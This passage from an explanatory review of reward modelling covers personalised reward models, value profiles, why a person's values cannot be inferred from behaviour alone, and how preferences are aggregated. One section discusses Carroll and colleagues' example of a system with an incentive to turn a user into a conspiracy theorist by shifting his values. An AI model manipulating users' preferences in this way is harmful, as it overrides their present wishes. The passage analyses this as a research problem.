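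The small drop of 2.8 points shows that the model did not overfit much to particular labellers, but it is weak evidence that labellers have similar tastes. A shared model can't adapt to individuals, so its only advantage with the training labellers is that their judgements helped to set the average. Among dozens of people, that advantage would be small even if their tastes were very different. If half of them liked short answers and half liked long ones, the model would be right about half the time for both the training labellers and new ones.

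OpenAI had also selected all the left-out labellers with a screening test, partly for how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. Such screening should reduce the differences between labellers that the five-group test is meant to detect. Its effect may have been small, though. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same sources without screening, and these people agreed with one another more often (77.3%) than the screened labellers did, perhaps because they judged easier comparisons. The unscreened group took no part in the five-group test, but they preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the training labellers did.

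Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers acknowledge that labellers could misjudge what a customer wanted. They conclude that their procedure matched the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. They call for more work on wider groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

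### How a personalised model handles a new person

A personalised reward model adds a term for the person judging. In the version that Barreto and colleagues propose, each answer has several scores, called reward features, and each person has a weight for every feature:

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 × φ_1(x, y) + … + w_hd × φ_d(x, y)

The features φ_1 to φ_d are the same for everyone, while w_h1 to w_hd are the weights of person h. The hierarchical model of Moral Machine answers had the same form, but its features were known facts about each dilemma. Here a language model learns the features from people's comparisons, so they have no names. The model handles a new person in five steps:

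1. Developers collect comparisons from many raters and label each one with an anonymous code for the rater.
2. They fit the features and all the raters' weights together, using the logistic rule.
3. They freeze the features and ask the new person to compare a few pairs of answers.
4. They fit only the new person's weights to those comparisons.
5. They score further answers with the frozen features and the new weights.

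Suppose the model has two features, which happen to correspond to brevity and warmth. Answer A scores 1.0 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and answer B scores 0.3 and 0.9. For someone with weights of 2 and 1, the rewards are 2.2 and 1.5, so the model predicts that they prefer A with probability 0.67. For someone with weights of 1 and 2, the rewards are 1.4 and 2.1, and the probability falls to 0.33.

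A few comparisons can be enough because they only have to set a small number of weights, rather than the roughly two billion parameters of the language model that Barreto and colleagues used. The fourth step is also an ordinary logistic regression, so its log-likelihood has no local peaks where a search could get stuck. But the method depends on the training raters having disagreed about the things that matter to the new person. If none of them cared about humour, the model may have no feature for it, and changing the weights can't add one. This is another reason to recruit many raters, besides the bound described earlier.

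### Simulated users

Barreto and colleagues first tested their model on simulated users. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, so there were 8,192 possible users. The model had no access to these properties and had to learn its own features from the users' comparisons. The researchers then adapted it to 500 users who were not in the training data.

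With 10 comparisons from each new user, the model predicted about 70% of their preferences, and its accuracy improved as the number of training raters grew. Two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with 10 comparisons in their prompts. Refitting the last layer of a shared reward model to each new user brought no improvement, apparently because training without distinguishing raters had discarded the information about how they differ.

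The simulation can heavily favour personalisation. When users are equally likely to like or dislike each property, every possible user has an equally common opposite, so no shared model can beat 50%. Real people share many tastes, such as a preference for correct answers. The shared model did better when the simulated users were more alike, while the personalised model's accuracy depended much less on how varied the users were.

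A second test used existing reward models as stand-ins for people, eight with one dataset and ten with another. The researchers left out one stand-in at a time and adapted their model to it with 50 comparisons. The personalised model matched or beat the shared one in most cases. However, the test included only pairs on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so the gain on ordinary pairs would probably be smaller. The researchers expect a larger gain with real people, because each stand-in was trained on data from many people, which averaged out some of their differences.

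### Tests on real people

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced meta reward modelling, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduced variational reward factorisation. Both studies used comparisons by real people. They tested their methods on PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which crowdworkers talked to chatbots and scored competing answers, with an average of about six conversations per person. They also used TL;DR, in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts.

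Meta reward modelling combines two shared scores using weights, and learns the starting weights for every new person. In training, the program adjusts the weights to fit a few of one rater's comparisons and tests them on that rater's other comparisons. It then changes the starting weights and the shared scores so that the adjusted weights predict those other comparisons better, giving extra influence to people whose preferences it predicts badly. For a new person, it takes one small step from the starting weights. In the example above, starting weights of 1.5 and 1.5 give both answers a reward of 1.8. If the newcomer picks A, a step of size 1 moves the weights to 1.85 and 1.15, and the predicted probability of picking A again rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Stopping after one step keeps the weights near their starting values, much as shrinkage does.

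Variational reward factorisation turns each of a person's comparisons into a bell curve over possible tastes and multiplies the curves. The combined curve is centred on an average that favours the narrower curves, and it narrows with every comparison. Its distance from each of several shared taste profiles then determines the person's weights. This calculation takes less than a millisecond once the language model has processed the comparisons, and nothing has to be refitted. One weakness is that two comparisons pointing to opposite tastes narrow the combined curve as much as two that agree, provided their own curves are equally wide.

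The table gives the percentage of preferences that each model predicted correctly. "Known" people supplied training data and "new" people did not. The gain is the personalised model's advantage over the shared one for new people. In the TL;DR rows, each known person supplied 150 training pairs.

| Method and dataset | Known / new people | Data from each new person | Shared model, known / new | Personalised model, known / new | Gain |
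|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta reward modelling, PRISM | about 643 / 643 | about 3 conversations | 64.3 / 64.2 | 64.8 / 64.9 | 0.7 |
| Meta reward modelling, TL;DR | 20 / 20 | 50 pairs | 68.1 / 68.2 | 69.0 / 69.5 | 1.3 |
| Variational factorisation, PRISM | 623 / 623 | about 10 pairs | 60.0 / 60.2 | 62.1 / 61.6 | 1.4 |
| Variational factorisation, TL;DR | 20 / 20 | 50 pairs | 61.5 / 60.4 | 63.3 / 62.4 | 2.0 |
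| Variational factorisation, PersonalLLM (simulated) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 9 pairs | 90.3 / 90.5 | 95.6 / 95.1 | 4.6 |

The gain is largest for the simulated users, whose tastes are random mixtures of the scores from ten reward models. The row shown is for the most varied of three simulated populations. For real people, the gains range from 0.7 to 2.0 points.

Most of the gain in accuracy for new people came from training on other people's comparisons, not from personalisation. Before any training on PRISM, the pretrained reward model that Cai and colleagues started from was right 59.5% of the time for new people. Training on other people's comparisons raised that to 64.2%, and personalisation added 0.7 points. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the same two steps raised accuracy from 54.9% to 60.2% and then to 61.6%.

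The starting model also matters more than personalisation. The two shared models differ by 4 points on PRISM, probably because Cai and colleagues started from a larger model already trained on human preferences. They report a higher figure, 65.2%, for their own method, but that version uses a newer starting model than the shared model apparently does, so the table gives the fairer comparison. Increasing size alone helped little, as accuracy for new people rose by only 0.6 points when Lee and colleagues replaced their language model with one about thirteen times as large.

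Small gains like these are hard to measure. The new people in the study by Lee and colleagues had about nine test pairs each, so the standard error of an accuracy near 60% across 623 of them is at least 0.65 points. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, as explained earlier, but a gain of 0.7 or 1.4 points is still not large compared with that error. Cai and colleagues repeated their test with 20 random splits into known and new people, and Lee and colleagues used five, but each study drew on the same participants every time, and there were only 40 for TL;DR.

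Accuracy also seems to vary widely from person to person, but chance could produce nearly all of the low scores. Meta reward modelling was right only 37.9% of the time for the tenth of new PRISM users it predicted worst, and 43.9% for the worst fifth. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone, and each person had nine test pairs, the unluckiest tenth would score about 37% and the unluckiest fifth about 42%. Researchers would need far longer records from each person to identify the people these models really predict badly.

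Accuracy depends only on which answer the model favours, whereas log-likelihood also depends on its confidence. On PRISM, the shared model in the study by Lee and colleagues had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 for always predicting 50%. The model personalised with variational factorisation scored 0.635. The typical probability given to the preferred answer was about 0.50 for the shared model and 0.53 for the personalised one. Part of this improvement comes from removing overconfidence, which requires no knowledge of the person. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence would score 0.673.

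Testing only on known people can lead developers to choose the wrong model. Lee and colleagues also tested PReF, an earlier personalised method, on the simulated users. PReF predicted 94.4% of known users' preferences, compared with 90.3% for the shared model. For new users, PReF predicted only 81.1%, while the shared model predicted 90.5%.

In both studies, the new people were a random subset of participants who had joined the same project and done the same task as the known people. The researchers also trained a separate model for each dataset. A harder test would leave every participant from one country out of the training data, or train on PRISM and test on TL;DR. Results by continent from the World Values Survey suggest that accuracy could fall on such tests, by an amount that depends on which countries the model was trained on.

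*MoF* (Park, 2026) personalises a language model using records of how people tagged films, rated products or wrote headlines and titles. The method uses a person's history to choose among shared scoring modules, so it needs no refitting for a new person. Park reports competitive results for users outside the training data. The tests sampled 100 training users and 50 test users from one benchmark, so they also don't show how well the method would work on another platform.

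### Describing a rater in words

A list of weights on unnamed features gives a user little idea of what the model has inferred. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, replace the weights with a value profile, which is a short description in plain language of the values that would explain a person's ratings. One language model writes the profile from some of a person's ratings, and a second uses it to predict the person's other ratings. Users could read and correct the profile.

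The researchers trained the second model on half of the raters in each dataset and tested it on the other half, with five random divisions. To measure how much a profile reveals, they compared the average negative log-likelihood, L, when the model had no information about the rater, when it had the profile, and when it had the original ratings:

share of information kept = (L_none − L_profile) / (L_none − L_ratings)

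If the three losses were 0.60, 0.53 and 0.50, for example, the profile would keep 0.07 of a possible 0.10 reduction in loss, or 70%. The best profiles kept more than 70% on all four large datasets. This is a share of the improvement possible from the ratings, which may itself be modest, so it doesn't mean the model predicted 70% of ratings correctly.

The four datasets cover American political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. The "raters" in the moral judgements dataset seem to be written statements of values rather than people, since the dataset supplies a true value profile for each and no demographic facts. Sorensen and colleagues also tried the method on PRISM, but the results from its 8,000 comparisons were noisy, so the evidence for value profiles is weaker for choices between chatbot answers than for opinions and content ratings.

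Demographic facts, such as age and gender, were a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. Even all the available facts together usually added little to the predictions, except in the survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly informative. A developer who balances a group of raters by age and gender may therefore still miss most of the ways raters disagree.

The researchers then tested how many profiles they needed. They took 100 profiles at random, chose a small set that together best predicted the training raters, and gave each new rater the one from that set that best fitted some of that rater's ratings. Two profiles kept 60% of the available information about toxicity ratings and 51% of that about political opinions, and eight did about as well as giving each rater their own profile. For hate speech and moral judgements, a few shared profiles kept much less. Either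 people disagree about those subjects in more ways, or the method failed to find the right groups.

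## From predicted choices to values

Even a perfect model of everyone's choices would not be enough to determine what people value, because different combinations of wants and ways of pursuing them can produce the same choices.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in terms of a reward and a planner. The reward R represents what the person wants by scoring each thing they could do in each situation. The planner p, which includes all the person's skills, habits and biases, turns that reward into behaviour, written p(R). They ask whether an observer who already knew p(R) completely, and so could predict the person perfectly, could work out R.

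Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the behaviour. The proof is short because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. The table shows three pairs of planner and reward that describe the same person in the running example, with ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

| Planner | Reward for an amount x | Chance of gambling, sure amount 40 | Chance of gambling, sure amount 50 | What the person wants |
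|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to choose the option with more expected reward | x^0.8 | 0.60 | 0.19 | More money |
| Tends to choose the option with less expected reward | −x^0.8 | 0.60 | 0.19 | Less money |
| Gambles at these rates whatever the reward | 0 | 0.60 | 0.19 | Nothing |

The three pairs have the same log-likelihood on any data, including choices in new tasks. But an assistant that relied on the second pair would try to make the person poorer.

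If the assistant can either give the person 100 or take 100 away, and can't tell whether the reward is R or −R, either action might be the worst one available. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its average loss is half the maximum possible loss, whichever reward is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show more generally that whatever an assistant does, there is some reward for which it loses at least half the maximum.

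When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any such pair can generate the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pair with zero reward is about that simple, because it consists of the behaviour and a short instruction to ignore the reward. Changing the signs of both planner and reward also adds very little to a program, so simplicity can't distinguish R from −R.

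They also argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for goods, and seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. The problem with −R remains even if the conjecture is false.

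### Why more people do not settle it

A model can fit a person's choices equally well by assuming that they tend to choose what they want or that they tend to choose the opposite, so there are 2^100 equally good ways to describe 100 people. Assuming that everyone has the same kind of planner leaves two, in which either everyone tends to choose what they want or everyone tends to choose the opposite. Each held-out person gets the same score under both in leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, so recording more people can't show which is correct.

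The hierarchical model described earlier avoids the problem by keeping β positive, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. This assumption is very plausible, but the analyst supplies it rather than inferring it from the choices.

It is hard to tell a cautious person from one who misjudges the odds, because both descriptions are plausible, unlike the claim that everyone wants less money. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure 25 and a 50% chance of 100. They may value money by its square root (ρ = 0.5) and judge the probability correctly, since 0.5 × √100 = √25. Or they may value money in proportion to its amount (ρ = 1) and treat every probability as its square, since 0.25 × 100 = 25. If they always pick the option they rate higher, both descriptions predict the same choice between any sure amount and any gamble with one prize. An adviser should respect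 the caution in the first case and explain the odds in the second. Gambles with two prizes could separate these two formulas, but the theorem guarantees that some other planner, combined with ρ = 1, would still fit the choices.

Data from more people can help if researchers make stronger assumptions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who share a reward but discount the future at different rates or act in different environments. Under certain conditions, the experts' behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant.

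For example, suppose two people can each have something worth 1 today or something worth v tomorrow, and the first waits but the second doesn't. A researcher who assumes that they multiply tomorrow's rewards by discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 respectively would infer that v is between 1.11 and 2. But if the true factors were 0.45 and 0.25, v would be between 2.22 and 4, entirely outside the inferred range. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes this risk and develops methods for estimating the discount factors along with the reward. All this work assumes that people share a reward, but whether they do is one of the things a researcher studying human values would want to find out.

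### Learning people's biases

A person probably has similar biases in similar tasks, so a program might be able to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated agents that moved around grids containing rewards and penalties. Some agents planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were too confident or too cautious about where their moves would take them.

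Shah and colleagues point out that assuming the same planner in every task doesn't rule out −R, so they tried two further assumptions. They gave one version of their program the true rewards for some of the tasks. For another, they assumed that the agents were close to optimal and started from a neural network trained on simulated optimal agents.

They scored each method by planning optimally for the reward it had inferred and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also tested how well each method predicted agents' moves on grids with different walls. The table shows the results, and its first column of figures covers 12 kinds of agent.

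| Method | Reward earned, all agents (%) | Reward earned, optimal agent (%) | Moves predicted, optimal agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Assume the agent is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Learn planner and rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
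| Learn planner and rewards, with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Use an exact planning formula instead of a neural network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

The method that best predicted the optimal agent's moves recovered almost none of its reward, while the least accurate method recovered the most. Several moves are often equally good, so a model can correctly identify where an agent is going but mispredict its route. Still, the results show that researchers can't use predictive accuracy on new tasks to decide which model has found the right values.

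Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the study used only simulated agents, and Shah and colleagues expect people's biases to differ between tasks. Eckstein and colleagues found that learning rates varied more between tasks than between people, which suggests the same. Knowing the true rewards in some tasks is also difficult with people. Laboratories pay participants, but have to assume that they want the money.

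People may also still be learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone whose choices improve over time. It proves that some methods can infer the person's reward in this setting and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

An observer who can intervene may learn more than one who only watches. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers people who try options repeatedly and sometimes misperceive the results. Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time, and a person notices 90% of its successes but mistakes 20% of its failures for successes. They see it succeed 62% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). They will therefore behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 62% of the time, and watching them for longer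 won't reveal the difference.

Confirmation bias, which makes people discount evidence against what they already believe, is easier to expose by experiment. If the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. This test can't detect every bias, because someone who overlooks some successes but notices every failure reacts to the forced failures as an unbiased person would. The proof also assumes a particular learning rule, and the test identifies a bias rather than what the person values.

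### When the human model is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the planner distorts the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this for rewards described by parameters θ, such as ρ. They measured the error in the human model by its divergence, the average log-likelihood lost by using the assumed planner instead of the true one.

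Their worst-case result applies when actions are continuous. For any dataset and any nonzero divergence, however small, there is a true planner within that divergence for which the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. But the proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

Their more hopeful result is a bound that holds when the log-likelihood is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c:

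expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The bound on the expected squared error is proportional to the average divergence. For example, if c is 2 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most 0.1.

Concavity implies that an action can't become less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. The running example breaks this condition. With a sure amount of 50 and β at 0.5, the probability of gambling falls from 0.26 to 0.19 as ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then rises to 0.50 at ρ = 1. The bound therefore doesn't cover a standard model of risky choice. Hong and colleagues also give a counterexample, but in their experiments, which included data from real people, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

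A good score on held-out people does not show that the divergence is small. The bound compares the assumed and true planners when both use the true θ, which nobody knows. A fitted model can predict well with the wrong θ if errors in its planner compensate. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one θ fits the data best, so their bound does not resolve the choice between R and −R.

### Normative assumptions

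Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree, so people must already share some normative assumptions.

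Researchers could assume, for instance, that people do fairly well in familiar tasks, or that a choice made after someone explains the odds counts for more than one made before. But these assumptions may not generalise across people either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people contradict expected utility theory.

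Researchers should therefore state their normative assumptions and report how their conclusions change under different ones, as they should with the prior on τ in a small study. The conclusion that people are risk-averse is much stronger if it holds both in models that allow for misjudged odds and in models that don't.

### Values that change

A further difficulty is that a person may not have one fixed reward. Pan and colleagues found that watching a stranger's choices shifted people's risk parameters. An AI system that talks to someone every day could have a larger effect.

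Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if a system showed him some. Seeing them scores −100 by his present reward and +100 by the reward he would have afterwards. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. If each viewing is scored by Bob's reward at the time, showing him conspiracy theories three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If every viewing is scored by his initial reward, the system should leave him alone. But if he already believed the theories at the start, the system should, under the same rule, keep him that way, even if he later began to doubt them.

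A perfect model of Bob would predict his choices before and after the change without showing which reward should count. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. For example, someone might dislike exercise until a coach persuades them to take it up.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which reward counts. Each rule either gives the system a reason to influence people in ways they may not want or makes it too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious rules allows only behaviour that scores at least as high as doing nothing under every one of a person's possible rewards. In Bob's case, the system can then only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of whose past or future wishes take priority.

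Changes in users' values also complicate testing. If a system has made its users more alike, they will be easier to predict, and its developers could mistake this for a better understanding of what users wanted. Testing on people who have never used the system avoids this.

### What an average preference loses

Even if researchers knew each person's values, they would still have to combine them to get a model of people in general. When 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, always giving the more popular answer fails the same 49% every time. Barreto and colleagues point out that giving each answer as often as people prefer it leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Finding out which answer each user prefers before choosing could satisfy everyone, but averaging the preferences discards that information.

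An average of choices also leaves out how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, US aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it would raise average utility by 3.2 units, but because 80% of users prefer not to see it, a shared reward model would score mentioning it lower than leaving it out.

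More comparisons would not correct this, because someone who gains 20 units and someone who gains 2 choose the same answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't identify average utility when the data don't record who is judging. How consistently a person answers could reflect how strongly they feel or how carefully they read. Adding up different people's utilities therefore requires another normative assumption, about how to compare one person's gain with another's.

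They also prove that a shared reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count if the data are unlimited and include every pair equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The average shares are then 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B comes first, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won. The model's ranking therefore depends on which answers the developers included and whom they recruited.

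Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average share would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer rather than one. They tested this on data in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When the model learned only from the helpfulness judgements, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores. The figure was 77% with only the harmlessness judgements, and it fell to 53% when the model learned from both without labels showing which was which. Developers could use such a fall to detect disagreement even if they don't know who gave each judgement, but not to decide whose view should prevail.

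Sometimes no set of scores can represent the average. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Under the logistic rule, each of these majorities requires a difference in scores of log 2, or about 0.69. But the three differences must add up to zero, because (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0 whatever the scores are. A shared model therefore fits best when it gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

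In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show that a more detailed model can make this problem worse. A model that can't distinguish A from C gives them the same score, which loses information but hides the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that a shared model's avoidable error is the sum of two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and the other from preferences that no single set of scores can fit. Adding detail reduces the first part but tends to increase the second. In data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

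These cycles exist only in the average. Each rater in the example has a consistent ranking, so a model with separate scores for each person could fit them all.

### Is there a general model of values?

Researchers disagree about whether one model could describe the values of people in general. The table shows what four positions imply for people whose choices were not used to fit the model.

| Position | A new person from a familiar population | A new person from an unfamiliar culture |
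|---|---|---|
| Shared features with personal weights | A few of their choices are enough to predict the rest | Equally predictable, if the people recorded already differed on the same features |
| A common evolved core | Predictable on matters such as fear and attachment, even without their data | Still predictable on those matters, but not on customs |
| A small number of dimensions | Accuracy stops improving after a moderate number of answers | The same dimensions describe them |
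| No single model | Predictable from others in their group | Poorly predicted until the model is fitted to people like them |

Barreto and colleagues' reward features are an example of shared structure with personal weights. The evidence for this position is encouraging but limited. A few comparisons from each new person improved predictions in simulations, but in the two tests on real people described earlier, the gain was at most 2 percentage points. It might be small because people mostly agree, because the comparisons were too few, or because the models had not learned the features that distinguish people.

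Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, argue that human values have a common core. They divide human values into those shared with other mammals, the effects of human cognition, and the products of several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the first part, they use the seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) offers a variant that pairs inherited reward systems with distinctively human forms of them, such as storytelling and gift-giving.

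Sarma and Hay propose that an AI system should start from this core and refine it by observing people, which might require fewer examples. The core would work like the population distribution in a hierarchical model, but it would come from biology instead of recorded choices. They also suggest that people who choose differently may still have compatible values. If one friend wants Indian food for the spice and another wants Italian for the noodles, a Thai restaurant could suit both. But they did not fit a model to anyone's choices, and a decision model has to predict how people weigh one emotion against another, which a list of seven emotions doesn't specify.

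A related argument is that human values have few dimensions because the brain circuits that generate basic rewards are small and can pass only limited information to the rest of the brain. If so, researchers would need far fewer observations to learn a person's values. One objection is that people learn their values over a lifetime, so a few innate rewards could produce very complicated values. Even a one-dimensional scale from bad to good can be hard to describe, because placing an action on it may require most of what a person knows about the world.

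The evidence on dimensions is mixed. In Sorensen and colleagues' study, a few shared value profiles were enough for toxicity ratings and political opinions, but not for hate speech or moral judgements.

Pluralists doubt that any single model would be adequate. Moderate pluralists claim only that one set of scores can't represent people who disagree, and the results on Borda counts and cycles support this. Strong pluralists claim that people in different cultures care about different things, not just about the same things to different degrees. Jiang and colleagues' survey results count against the strong claim, at least for prediction, because a model trained on people from six continents matched or beat the regional models everywhere. But everyone answered the same questions, so the survey could not detect values that those questions didn't cover.

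Finding a pattern of choices in every population would not show that it reflects people's values. For example, Ruggeri and colleagues found present bias in all 61 countries they studied. This could be because people care more about the present, or because they give in to temptations they would rather resist. Both explanations predict the same choices.
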